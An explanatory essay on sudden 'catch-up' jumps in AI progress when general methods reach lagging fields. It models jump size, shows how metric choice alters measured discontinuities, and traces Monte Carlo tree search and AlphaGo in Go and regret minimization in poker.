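# Sudden catch-up when general-purpose AI methods reach lagging domains

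## How a catch-up jump arises and how its size is measured

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Computers overtook the best human players at chess, checkers and Othello by searching quickly through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with a formula. The same approach failed at Go for over three decades because nobody could find a good formula, and the strongest programs stood at 6 kyu, a modest amateur rank. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reports that the best program had reached 4 dan, nine ranks above 6 kyu and inside the top 5% of the roughly 30,000 ranked players on the server where it played.

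Several other fields of AI have followed roughly this pattern. Progress was slow for years while researchers relied on hand-built systems, each designed for one task, and then came in a burst when they applied a method that had already worked elsewhere. This burst is called a catch-up jump. The broader question is how many of AI's apparent discontinuities, the points where progress rose far above its past trend, are catch-up jumps. If most are, they are mainly evidence of how unevenly researchers had applied existing methods, and weaker evidence of how fast the best methods can improve.

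### The methods and what they replace

A general-purpose method is a learning or search method that works in many fields with little change. Four come up most often. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each move from the average result of many simulated games, and runs more simulations on the branches that have done well so far. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays a game such as poker against itself and shifts towards the choices that would have worked better. Its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Convolutional networks are neural networks that apply the same small learned filters to every part of an image. Transformers are neural networks that process text or other sequences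 by learning how much weight each element should give to every other.

In a hand-engineered system, people designed the main parts (features, rules, evaluation functions, pipelines) for one task. Traditional Go programs are a good example. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, describe hand-entered databases of many thousands of patterns covering openings, corner play and tactics, which sometimes took expert players years to build.

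The line between general and domain-specific methods is blurry. MoGo, one of the early tree-search programs, still used four short rules of Go tactics to keep its random games plausible. The method was also first assembled in Go, from ingredients developed elsewhere. Random simulation had worked earlier in backgammon, poker and Scrabble, but Go programmers were the first to build a search tree from the simulations, and other games later adopted the combination.

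A lagging domain is a field whose best systems are weaker than an existing method could make them, because nobody has yet applied that method well there. Usually nobody can tell that a field lags until somebody has made the method work there. Even then, the success doesn't prove that the field had been lagging all along, because the computers and data available earlier may not have been good enough for the method to outperform the field's best systems.

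### A simple model of the jump

The following arithmetic is an illustration, with no field's data behind it. Suppose a hand-engineered approach gains *a* points of performance a year. A general method, if anyone were applying it in that field, would gain *b* points a year, with *b* larger than *a*. Start the clock at the moment when the general method could first have matched the old approach, and suppose that nobody tries it for *L* years. Over that time the record rises by *aL*, while the performance that the general method could deliver rises by *bL*. When somebody finally applies it, the record jumps by the difference:

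jump = (*b* − *a*)*L* points, or (*b* − *a*)*L* / *a* years of past progress.

If *a* = 10, *b* = 30 and *L* = 5, the old approach has gained 50 points since the start and the general method can deliver 150, so the record jumps by 100 points. At ten points a year, the old approach would have needed ten years to gain that much.

The size in years can also be written (*b*/*a* − 1)*L*, which shows that it depends on the ratio of the two rates and the length of the delay. With a three-to-one ratio, every year of delay adds two years to the jump. The figure can become very large when the field was nearly stagnant. If *a* is 2 and the other values stay the same, the jump grows only from 100 points to 140, but it now equals 70 years of past progress. A jump can therefore look large partly because earlier progress was very slow. The model also implies that the field should keep improving at the faster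 rate *b* afterwards, so a single leap followed by a return to the old pace needs another explanation.

The usual explanation for why *b* would exceed *a* comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on seventy years of AI research. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it improve as a result. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a field tend to complicate their systems in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton's evidence comes from prominent successes such as chess, so it doesn't establish how often the general method improves faster in less prominent fields.

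The model leaves out several complications. A method rarely performs at its best when first applied to a domain, because someone has to adapt it. For instance, the first Go program to use tree search only matched the traditional ones, and the large gains came with later refinements. Adaptation therefore spreads the jump over a few years of rapid progress. Noise also matters, because a jump of 100 points means less in a field whose record often moves by 60. Finally, researchers often build hybrid systems, which use learned components within a hand-engineered design. Some of the general method's advantage then enters the record early, through one component, and there may never be a clean switch to observe.

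*L* is also hard to measure because it starts only when the method could have matched the old approach in the new field, which may be years after the method's first clear success. The transfer lag, the time between that first success and the method's first win in another field, can be calculated from dates.

### Counting how many years early a result came

Measuring a jump in years of past progress makes it possible to compare very different fields. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes the procedure in the most detail. The group wanted to know how often technologies of any kind jump, as a baseline for what to expect of AI. Its researchers take the last record before the event, extrapolate the earlier trend, and count how many years early the new result came. In their example, the last record is 600 units, set five years ago, and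 past progress is two units a year. A new device then reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the device came 95 years early. When the earlier trend is a steady straight line, this method gives the same figure as the model above.

AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large. The example with *a* = 10 is exactly at the lower threshold. With the same five-year delay, the general method would have to improve 21 times as fast as the old approach to reach the upper threshold, so delay alone is unlikely to produce a large jump.

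Choosing the trend takes judgement. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the researchers normally treat progress as either linear or exponential, favour exponential when the data are ambiguous, and accept a new, faster growth rate only from the third data point on. The choice can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The investigation puts the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but it was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which the naval data resemble. The researchers therefore also judge whether each result clearly departs from an established trend, and call the discontinuity robust if it does. They found ten events that were both large and robust, among trends they had picked because these looked likely to jump.

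The procedure does not count a jump as a discontinuity if it only brings a field back to its old trend. This rule matters particularly for lagging domains. A field could stand still for decades and then make all the missing progress at once, and the jump would not count, even though participants might well remember it as a revolution.

Go gives a rough sense of how large a ten-year jump is. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one rank a year over three decades, and contest results from before 2001 suggest a slightly slower rate. At one rank a year, a gain of nine ranks in about five years came about four years early. By this crude estimate, a change that its participants called a new paradigm falls well short of a ten-year jump, at least when measured in ranks.

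### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best system for labelling images gets 40% of them wrong in one year, 35% the next and 30% the year after. Then a new method brings the error rate down to 3% in a single year. Researchers could plot the error rate itself, its logarithm (which treats each halving of the error as an equal step) or its reciprocal, one divided by the error rate. Extrapolating each as a straight line gives:

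| Metric | Past progress per year | Progress in the jump year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 5 | 27 | 4.4 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of error rate | 0.062 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1 / error rate | 0.0042 | 0.30 | 71 |

The same result is therefore a discontinuity in the logarithm of the error rate but not in the error rate itself. The reverse cannot happen when trends are straight lines and errors only fall, because a drop of one percentage point is a larger proportional improvement when the error is already lower. Using raw error also limits how large the jump can be. In this example, only 30 percentage points of error remained, so even a perfect system would have come only five years early. Anyone who plotted raw error would have ruled out a ten-year discontinuity before the new method appeared.

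The choice also changes the size of the jump measured in real data. AlexNet, a convolutional network, cut the error in the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest to 16.4%, when no entry in the previous two years had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this result three years ahead of the earlier trend when measured by raw error, four by log error and six by the reciprocal of the error. None of these reaches ten years, though two earlier contests are hardly enough to establish a trend.

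There are decent reasons to prefer the logarithm or the reciprocal. Going from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both remove one point of error. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) revises its author's earlier claim that the field was "slowing down". That claim was based on shrinking yearly gains in percentage accuracy, but accuracy must flatten near 100% however fast the errors disappear. Grace makes the same point about machine translation, where an extra point of accuracy is arguably more useful at 90% than at 30%. The best metric depends on what one wants to know, and someone who chooses it after seeing the data can get almost any answer.

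Games have their own scale. An Elo rating measures playing strength so that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the version that Gelly and Silver give for a server where Go programs played one another is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.316, or 76%. Where draws are possible, the formula gives an expected score, with a draw worth half a win. The 100-point jump in the simple model would give the new program a 64% chance of beating the old one, which is a noticeable advantage but far from overwhelming.

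The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a 100-point gap means the same odds between beginners as between champions. Elo therefore has no ceiling, unlike percentage scores, which flatten as they near 100%. It also has no fixed zero, and ratings from different pools of players are not comparable.

### Other causes of a jump

The most obvious rival explanation for a jump is more computing power. Grace describes a case from 2008, when the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose sharply. The association had just moved to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, but by less. The difference was close to the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time, so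 the hardware and the new program each accounted for part of the jump.

Progress elsewhere may not split so cleanly between method and computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language researchers favoured before transformers. To predict text as well as a transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2017, they estimated a factor of roughly 77. Because the method's advantage grows with the computation used, no single number can describe how much of the progress is due to each, and *b* in the simple model is not a constant. A general method that looks barely competitive on cheap hardware might be far ahead on expensive hardware, so the timing of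 the jump could depend on when somebody paid for enough computers.

New data can also produce a catch-up jump. The Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* lists six celebrated advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, they came about eighteen years after the central algorithm was published, but less than three years after the key dataset became available. Convolutional networks were 25 years old when one of them came close to human performance at classifying objects, and the ImageNet collection it learned from was four years old. If the missing ingredient was data, the method could not have succeeded much sooner, and the relevant delay is nearer four years than 25. However, six famous successes can't show how many good datasets led to no advance, and the essay uses the word "dataset" loosely, to include a set of video games for programs to play.

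Growth in the number of people working on a problem is harder to rule out as a cause, because hardly anyone records that number. Grace assumes that it stays roughly stable over a few years, so a sudden jump probably has another cause. That seems reasonable for a settled field, but less so under neglect, meaning a low level of money and skilled effort compared with what a problem's importance would later attract. Individuals, pairs and small university groups wrote most of the Go programs in her survey. When a rich laboratory enters a field like that with a new method, the method and the effort change together, so a fair comparison would require knowing what the same laboratory could have done with the old method.

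Finally, an apparent jump may come from a change in the measure. Early in 2012, the leading programs on the Chess Engine Grand Tournament list all lost around 200 rating points at once. The programs had not got worse, since the 2011 versions were still available. The list's keepers had most likely adjusted their method. Chess programs had gained an average of fifty points a year, so an equal adjustment upward would have looked like four years of progress. Rating the old programs again under the new method reveals this kind of jump, if copies of them still exist.

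## Monte Carlo tree search and then neural networks in computer Go

General-purpose methods transformed computer Go twice, first when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and again when they began adding deep neural networks in late 2014. Go programs have a long record of ratings and matches, so we can estimate how far each change raised their strength above the earlier trend.

### Why chess methods failed in Go

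A traditional chess program builds a tree of possible moves and replies. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming each player picks their best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the result.

The tree is much wider in Go. Gelly and colleagues estimate about 200 possible moves per turn, against 37 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.9 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. At best, pruning reduces these numbers to roughly their square roots, about 1,400 and 40,000, but the gap grows with every further move.

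A good evaluation function might have made a shallow search worthwhile. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful estimate of who is ahead. In Go, a player who has surrounded more territory may be losing because the opponent's stones are better placed for later, and a move's effect may not appear for another 50 or 100 moves. Gelly and Silver call such simple measures "next to worthless" in Go.

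Programmers responded by dividing the board into local problems. The Many Faces of Go, a program by David Fotland, ran a small alpha-beta search around each block of connected stones to decide whether the opponent could capture it. It used the results to score positions in a second search over the whole board. The open-source program GNU Go had specialised routines for capturing stones, connecting groups and forming eyes, which are enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. It estimated the value of each legal move from its effect on these local goals.

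Go programs with this design gained little from faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs used it to search deeper.

### Building a tree from simulated games

The idea of judging Go positions by random play was already thirteen years old in 2006. Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) describes a program that finished the game from a given position with random moves, counted the score, and repeated this many times. A finished game of Go is easy to score, unlike an unfinished one. Random games are informative because a player who is well ahead will win from most continuations. The program still played at only about 25 kyu, close to beginner level.

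One weakness of plain averages is that they treat good and bad replies alike. A move that wins against 50 replies and loses to one obvious reply looks excellent on average. The program Crazy Stone, by Rémi Coulom, addressed this in 2006 by growing a search tree out of the simulations. Each simulation in Monte Carlo tree search has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing the highest-scoring move at each position.
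2. Expansion: when it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. Playout: it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
4. Backup: it adds the win or loss to the totals of every position in the tree that the simulation passed through.

As results accumulate, the program increasingly simulates the strongest replies for both sides. Most simulations of a bad move then include its obvious refutation, which lowers the move's average. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average.

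The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, published a rule for this in 2006 called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. In the version used for Go, the score of a move *a* is:

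score(*a*) = *W*(*a*)/*N*(*a*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / *N*(*a*))

Here *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, *W*(*a*) is how many of them the player won, *N* is the total number of simulations from the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, divided among three moves, and *c* is 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, which gives:

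| Move | Wins / simulations | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Q | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| R | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries R next, although R has the worst average, because ten simulations are too few to rule it out. If the next four simulations of R are all losses, its score falls to 0.86 and the program switches to Q. If *c* were 0.2, the bonuses would be a fifth as large and the program would have chosen P at the start. When it is the opponent's turn, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

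Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows. Their experiments used artificial game trees and a sailing problem, not Go. On the artificial trees, UCT needed about as many steps as alpha-beta search to find the right move reliably. Its advantage in Go probably came more from not needing an evaluation function than from searching more efficiently. The French program MoGo applied UCT to Go in the same year, so this part of the method reached Go with almost no delay.

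### What RAVE and better playouts added

Basic tree search estimates the value of each move in each position separately, which is slow. MoGo's programmers therefore added rapid action value estimation, or RAVE, which scores a move by every simulation in which the player made it at any later point. This relies on the assumption that a good move now will usually still be good a few turns later. Gelly and Silver give an example with six simulations. Move *a* lost both simulations in which it was played immediately, while move *b* won two out of three, so *b* has the higher direct average. But the player won three of the five simulations that included *a* at some later stage, and only two of the five that included *b*, so *a* has the higher RAVE average.

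RAVE collects evidence quickly but can mislead, especially in close fights, where one nearby stone can make a move useless or vital. MoGo therefore combined the two estimates:

value = (1 − β) × direct average + β × RAVE average, with β = √(*k* / (3*N* + *k*))

*N* is again the total number of simulations from the position, and the two averages count equally when *N* equals the constant *k*. If *k* is 1,000, RAVE has all the weight at first, half after 1,000 simulations and 18% after 10,000. MoGo performed best with *k* at 1,000 or more.

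Gelly and Silver (2008), in *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 × 9 Computer Go*, measured each addition by playing thousands of games against GNU Go on the small 9×9 board, with 3,000 simulations per move. The Elo differences below come from putting their winning rates into the standard formula:

| Version of MoGo | Wins against GNU Go | Elo relative to GNU Go | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 1.8% | −691 | |
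| With MoGo's playout rules | 24% | −201 | 490 |
| With RAVE | 60% | +74 | 275 |
| With learned starting values | 69% | +139 | 65 |

The biggest gain came from a few hand-written rules, such as rescuing stones the opponent threatens to capture. So with few simulations, the general method was hopeless without some knowledge of Go. The starting values in the last row came from a function that had learned the worth of small stone patterns through self-play, though MoGo's programmers later replaced it with an improved hand-written one.

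More computation also helped. On a server where Go programs play one another, MoGo's rating rose from 1,960 with 3,000 simulations per move to 2,320 with around 70,000, or about 80 Elo for each doubling. A better formula for β added another 80 Elo on the 9×9 board and more than 100 on the full 19×19 board.

Crazy Stone's second version learned its playout patterns from expert games. Coulom treated each human move as a contest in which the chosen pattern had beaten every alternative, and calculated an Elo rating for each pattern. Playouts then picked moves with probability proportional to their patterns' strengths. But stronger playouts could make the whole program weaker, because predictable playouts repeat the same mistakes. The program Erica instead adjusted its playouts until their average results matched those of a deep search, and it won the 19×19 event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

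### The size of the jump between 2006 and 2012

In 2006, GNU Go and The Many Faces of Go were rated about 1,800 on the 9×9 board. By 2007, MoGo and Crazy Stone had reached about 2,500, a difference that gives the stronger program an expected score of 98%. The Many Faces of Go gained around 900 points by 2010, after its author added tree search. In 2009, the program Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a professional of the highest rank, in an even 9×9 game.

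The change was slower on the full board. Traditional programs had reached 5 or 6 kyu on KGS, a server where programs play ranked human opponents. MoGo reached 2 kyu in 2007, and Zen later became the first program to hold a dan rank there. Zen was at 3 dan in 2010 and 4 dan by early 2011. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* puts it at 6 dan in 2012, in games with 15 seconds per move. Grace found that Zen improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

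Handicap matches show a similar pace. The weaker player receives extra stones at the start, roughly one for each amateur rank of difference. Gelly and colleagues and the British Go Association list these wins against professionals on the full board:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 |
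| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 |

These were exhibition games, and it is unclear how seriously the professionals took them. The hardware also varied. MoGo ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer for its 2008 win, while Crazy Stone used an eight-core personal computer that year.

### Whether tree search broke the trend

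Gelly and Silver describe an initial jump followed by improvement of more than one rank a year. The jump on the full board was three or four ranks in roughly a year, which is above Grace's long-run average of one stone a year. But progress had been uneven before. In the Ing Challenge, an annual contest against trainee professionals, the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and later did not improve for three years. On this evidence, the 2007 jump on the full board was no larger than an earlier fluctuation.

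Progress was not much faster afterwards either. A straight line through the older results would have predicted Zen's strength reasonably well.

Tree search may still have made a large difference, because the old methods might not have kept improving at their earlier rate. The British Go Association reports that progress had slowed by 2006, and faster processors had largely stopped helping. If the traditional programs would have remained near 5 kyu, the new method caused most of the improvement up to 2012, even though the graph shows only a modest departure from trend. This reading fits the simple model of a catch-up jump. If the old approach had nearly stopped improving and the new one gained about one rank a year, a delay of three or four years would produce a jump of three or four ranks. But nobody knows when tree search could first have matched the traditional programs, so the length of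 the delay is a guess.

Grace estimates that better hardware accounts for around half of the progress over three decades, based on tests in which doubling a program's simulations added about 100 Elo, with smaller gains at higher levels. The programs in these tests all used simulated games, so they are weak evidence about the years before 2006, when the leading programs could barely use extra power. The share also depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If processors double in power every two years, 100 Elo per doubling is 50 Elo a year. That is half a stone if a stone is worth 100 Elo, but only about a fifth if it is worth 230, the conversion that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later used.

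Tree search probably produced a real jump in playing strength on the small board and revived slowing progress on the large one. It also let programs benefit from better hardware again. A sudden rise in spending is an unlikely explanation for these gains, because small groups were still writing most of the leading programs.

### The limits of tree search

Progress then slowed again. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that from 2012 until AlphaGo appeared in October 2015, the strongest programs could beat top professionals with a four-stone handicap but not with three. The British Go Association, however, records a three-stone win by Zen in June 2013.

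Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, found one likely cause. They tested leading programs on 15 positions on the 9×9 board in which White was clearly winning because two separate groups were safe. The playouts often killed one of the groups by accident. If a playout handles each of two independent fights correctly 60% of the time, it gets both right only 36% of the time, and the program misjudges who is winning. Even with 128,000 playouts, Fuego's estimate of Black's chance of winning stayed above 30% in every position.

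They also tested 33 positions involving *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can safely attack. Zen solved all of them at its best setting, and three other programs with extensive Go knowledge solved at least 30. Fuego, which had no knowledge of *seki* in its playouts, failed about half. For most programs, extra playouts helped only slightly. By 2013, the strongest programs were hybrids whose remaining weaknesses were hard to fix with more search, and programmers were again adding knowledge of Go by hand.

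### Policy and value networks in AlphaGo

As early as 1994, Schraudolph and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict which player would own each point on the board, and it beat The Many Faces of Go at a low difficulty setting on the 9×9 board. In late 2014, two teams independently trained deep convolutional networks to predict the next move in expert games. These networks were larger than earlier ones and received more training. Clark and Storkey's network was right 41% to 44% of the time, better than earlier methods, and ten days later DeepMind released one that reached 55%.

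DeepMind's program AlphaGo used two kinds of network inside the tree search. The policy network takes a board position and estimates the probability that an expert would play each move. AlphaGo made the exploration bonus in the selection step proportional to this probability, so an untried move with a probability of 40% received forty times the bonus of one with 1%. This greatly reduced the number of moves that the search had to explore in depth.

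The value network estimated the chance of winning directly from a position, so it was in effect the evaluation function that programmers had failed to write by hand. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of a quick playout. The evaluation of a position with two safe groups therefore no longer depended only on random moves keeping both alive.

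DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from expert games, which took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. A copy then improved by playing against itself, and its games supplied another 30 million positions for the value network. Lee and colleagues estimate that a team with four graphics processors would have needed about a year for the training, not counting the time to generate the games.

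AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. A single-machine version also won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. That version had an Elo rating of 2,890, and the version that ran on many machines had a rating of 3,140.

The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* emphasises how much hardware contributed to this strength. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. But spreading the search over many machines accounts for only 250 Elo, and the single-machine version was already far ahead of its rivals. The effect of the computation used for training is harder to separate from that of the method, because the networks could not have reached the same quality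 without it.

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games. Its single network gave both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. The network started with random weights and played against itself, using tree search to choose each move. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of each game. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better examples for the next round of training. AlphaGo Zero used no playouts, so it also needed no hand-written playout knowledge. AlphaZero later applied almost the same method to chess and shogi.

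After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than all the earlier versions. Grace notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. That corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo. Grace also estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best players.

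### How far ahead of trend the networks came

The most detailed estimate comes from a 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI alignment researchers who disagreed about how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. Christiano first measured progress in stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012. By his count, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which was close to the old trend. One of those stones came from more computation during play.

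He found that the final system was much further ahead of trend. He called it AlphaZero, although the paper he cited is about AlphaGo Zero. It was about eight stones stronger again, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computation and estimated a lead of roughly five or six years.

Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo. He took past progress to be about 200 points a year and put the final system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. The arithmetic is:

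3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress, in about 5 years, so 11 years ahead of trend.

He attributed at least two of these years to the hardware used during play. He also thought that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, which reduced the lead to seven to nine years. He finally settled on about ten years, which he conceded was much larger than his earlier figure of five. AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten years, so whether the jump qualifies depends on how much one subtracts for hardware and self-play.

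Christiano's figures suggest that most of the lead, and the sharpest break from trend, came after AlphaGo's first success, its victory over Fan Hui. At DeepMind's 230 Elo per stone, four or five stones is around 1,000 points, which would have taken five years at the old rate and took four. The remaining 2,200 points came in the two years to October 2017, at more than five times the old rate.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring the jump in stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if researchers measured it in handicap pawns, and suspected that someone looking back could always find a scale on which progress seemed smooth. He considered going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. He also doubted that AlphaGo Zero could be eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, because he would not have been shocked if even a perfect player couldn't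 beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

Handicap stones compress the top of the scale. The graphs on computer-go.info treat each professional grade as a third of a stone, so the range from 1 dan to 9 dan professional covers less than three stones. At the old rate, a program could pass through it in under three years. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant the fixed Elo difference between neighbouring amateur ranks, and that the graph behind his trend dated from before AlphaGo. This answers the charge that he chose the scale in hindsight, and it means that his eight stones did not refer to actual handicap games.

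His two estimates still differ by a factor of two, largely because they use different conversions between ranks, Elo and years. Neither accounts for the change in effort when DeepMind put a large engineering team to work on Go along with its new method.

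## Regret minimization in poker

Poker programs moved to a general method at about the same time as Go programs, but they had to deal with hidden information. Unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board, a poker player has to act without knowing the opponent's cards. Researchers have mostly studied Texas hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and the dealer reveals up to five shared ones, with betting at each stage. In the limit version the rules fix the size of every bet, while in the no-limit version players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

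### Programs before 2007

Early poker programs mostly followed hand-written rules. A program would estimate its chance of winning from the cards it could see, then fold, call or raise according to a formula. Such rules tend to make a program predictable. If it raises only with strong hands, its opponents learn to fold whenever it raises.

The alternative was to calculate a Nash equilibrium by linear programming, which optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints. By 1997 researchers could do this for poker games with up to 140,000 positions, but two-player limit hold'em has nearly 10^18. Billings, Burch and colleagues solved simplified models with about 10^7 positions and used the solutions to play the real game (*Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, 2003). *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the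 result as the first competitive poker program.

Larger models of poker were difficult to solve because even efficient linear programming needs memory that grows with the square of the number of decision points. Each decision point is defined by everything a player knows when choosing an action: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. A model with ten times as many decision points needs a hundred times the memory.

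### Why ordinary search fails with hidden cards

A chess program can score a position without using information about how the players reached it. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. In their version, one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. In equilibrium, both players pick each move a third of the time. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will do this calculates that all three moves are worth zero, so it could settle on always playing rock, and an opponent who notices will always play paper.

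A bluff, or a bet with a weak hand, makes money only if the opponent thinks the hand might be strong, and that depends on how often the program bets with strong hands. The bluff's value therefore depends on what the program would have done with cards it doesn't hold. A search that treats the current position in isolation leaves this out, whether it scores positions with a formula or with simulated games.

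### Regret matching

Regret measures how much better a player would have done by always choosing one particular move. After some number of rounds, the regret for move *a* is:

R(*a*) = sum over rounds of (what *a* would have earned − what the player actually earned)

Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, chooses the next move at random, in proportion to the positive regrets:

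P(*a*) = R⁺(*a*) / (sum of R⁺ over all moves)

Here R⁺(*a*) equals R(*a*) when that is positive and zero otherwise. If no move has positive regret, all get equal probability.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1 and a loss costs 1, and the player starts by losing with rock to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. The player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Two more unlucky rounds might go like this:

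| Round | Player | Opponent | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The player has reached the equilibrium, but only because the opponent happened to use each move once. If the player loses to paper with rock again in round 4, the totals become 3, 4 and 5, and the probabilities move to 25%, 33% and 42%. The current strategy can keep drifting like this, while the average strategy over all rounds settles down.

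To see why, suppose players A and B both use regret matching for many rounds, and A wins an average of *v* per round. If A's average regret is at most a small number ε, no fixed strategy would have won A more than *v* + ε per round against B's average mix of moves. B loses exactly what A wins, so if B's average regret is also at most ε, A's average mix would have won at least *v* − ε against any fixed strategy. So if both play their average mixes, A's expected winnings are between *v* − ε and *v* + ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. With three or more players, one player's gain no longer equals another's loss, so this argument doesn't apply.

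### Applying the rule at every decision point

Zinkevich and colleagues' counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a separate regret total for every action at every decision point. A poker program could in principle treat each complete plan of play as a single move instead, but even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 complete plans.

Suppose the program holds a pair of twos and faces a raise. It calculates what folding, calling or raising again would each earn if both players then followed their current strategies, and subtracts what its current mix of actions would earn. It multiplies each difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the program always played to reach it. Leaving out the program's own probability of getting there lets it keep learning about situations it currently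 avoids.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a strategy's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point. The program can therefore apply regret matching at each point independently, and its average strategy still approaches equilibrium. The guaranteed limit on error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the error may take four times as many. Memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points.

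### How quickly the solvable games grew

The largest model in the 2007 work had 1.65 × 10^12 positions, and four processors solved it in under two weeks. Linear programming had handled about 10^7 positions, but other iterative methods had just reached 10^10, so CFR itself increased the size of solvable models by a factor of about a hundred.

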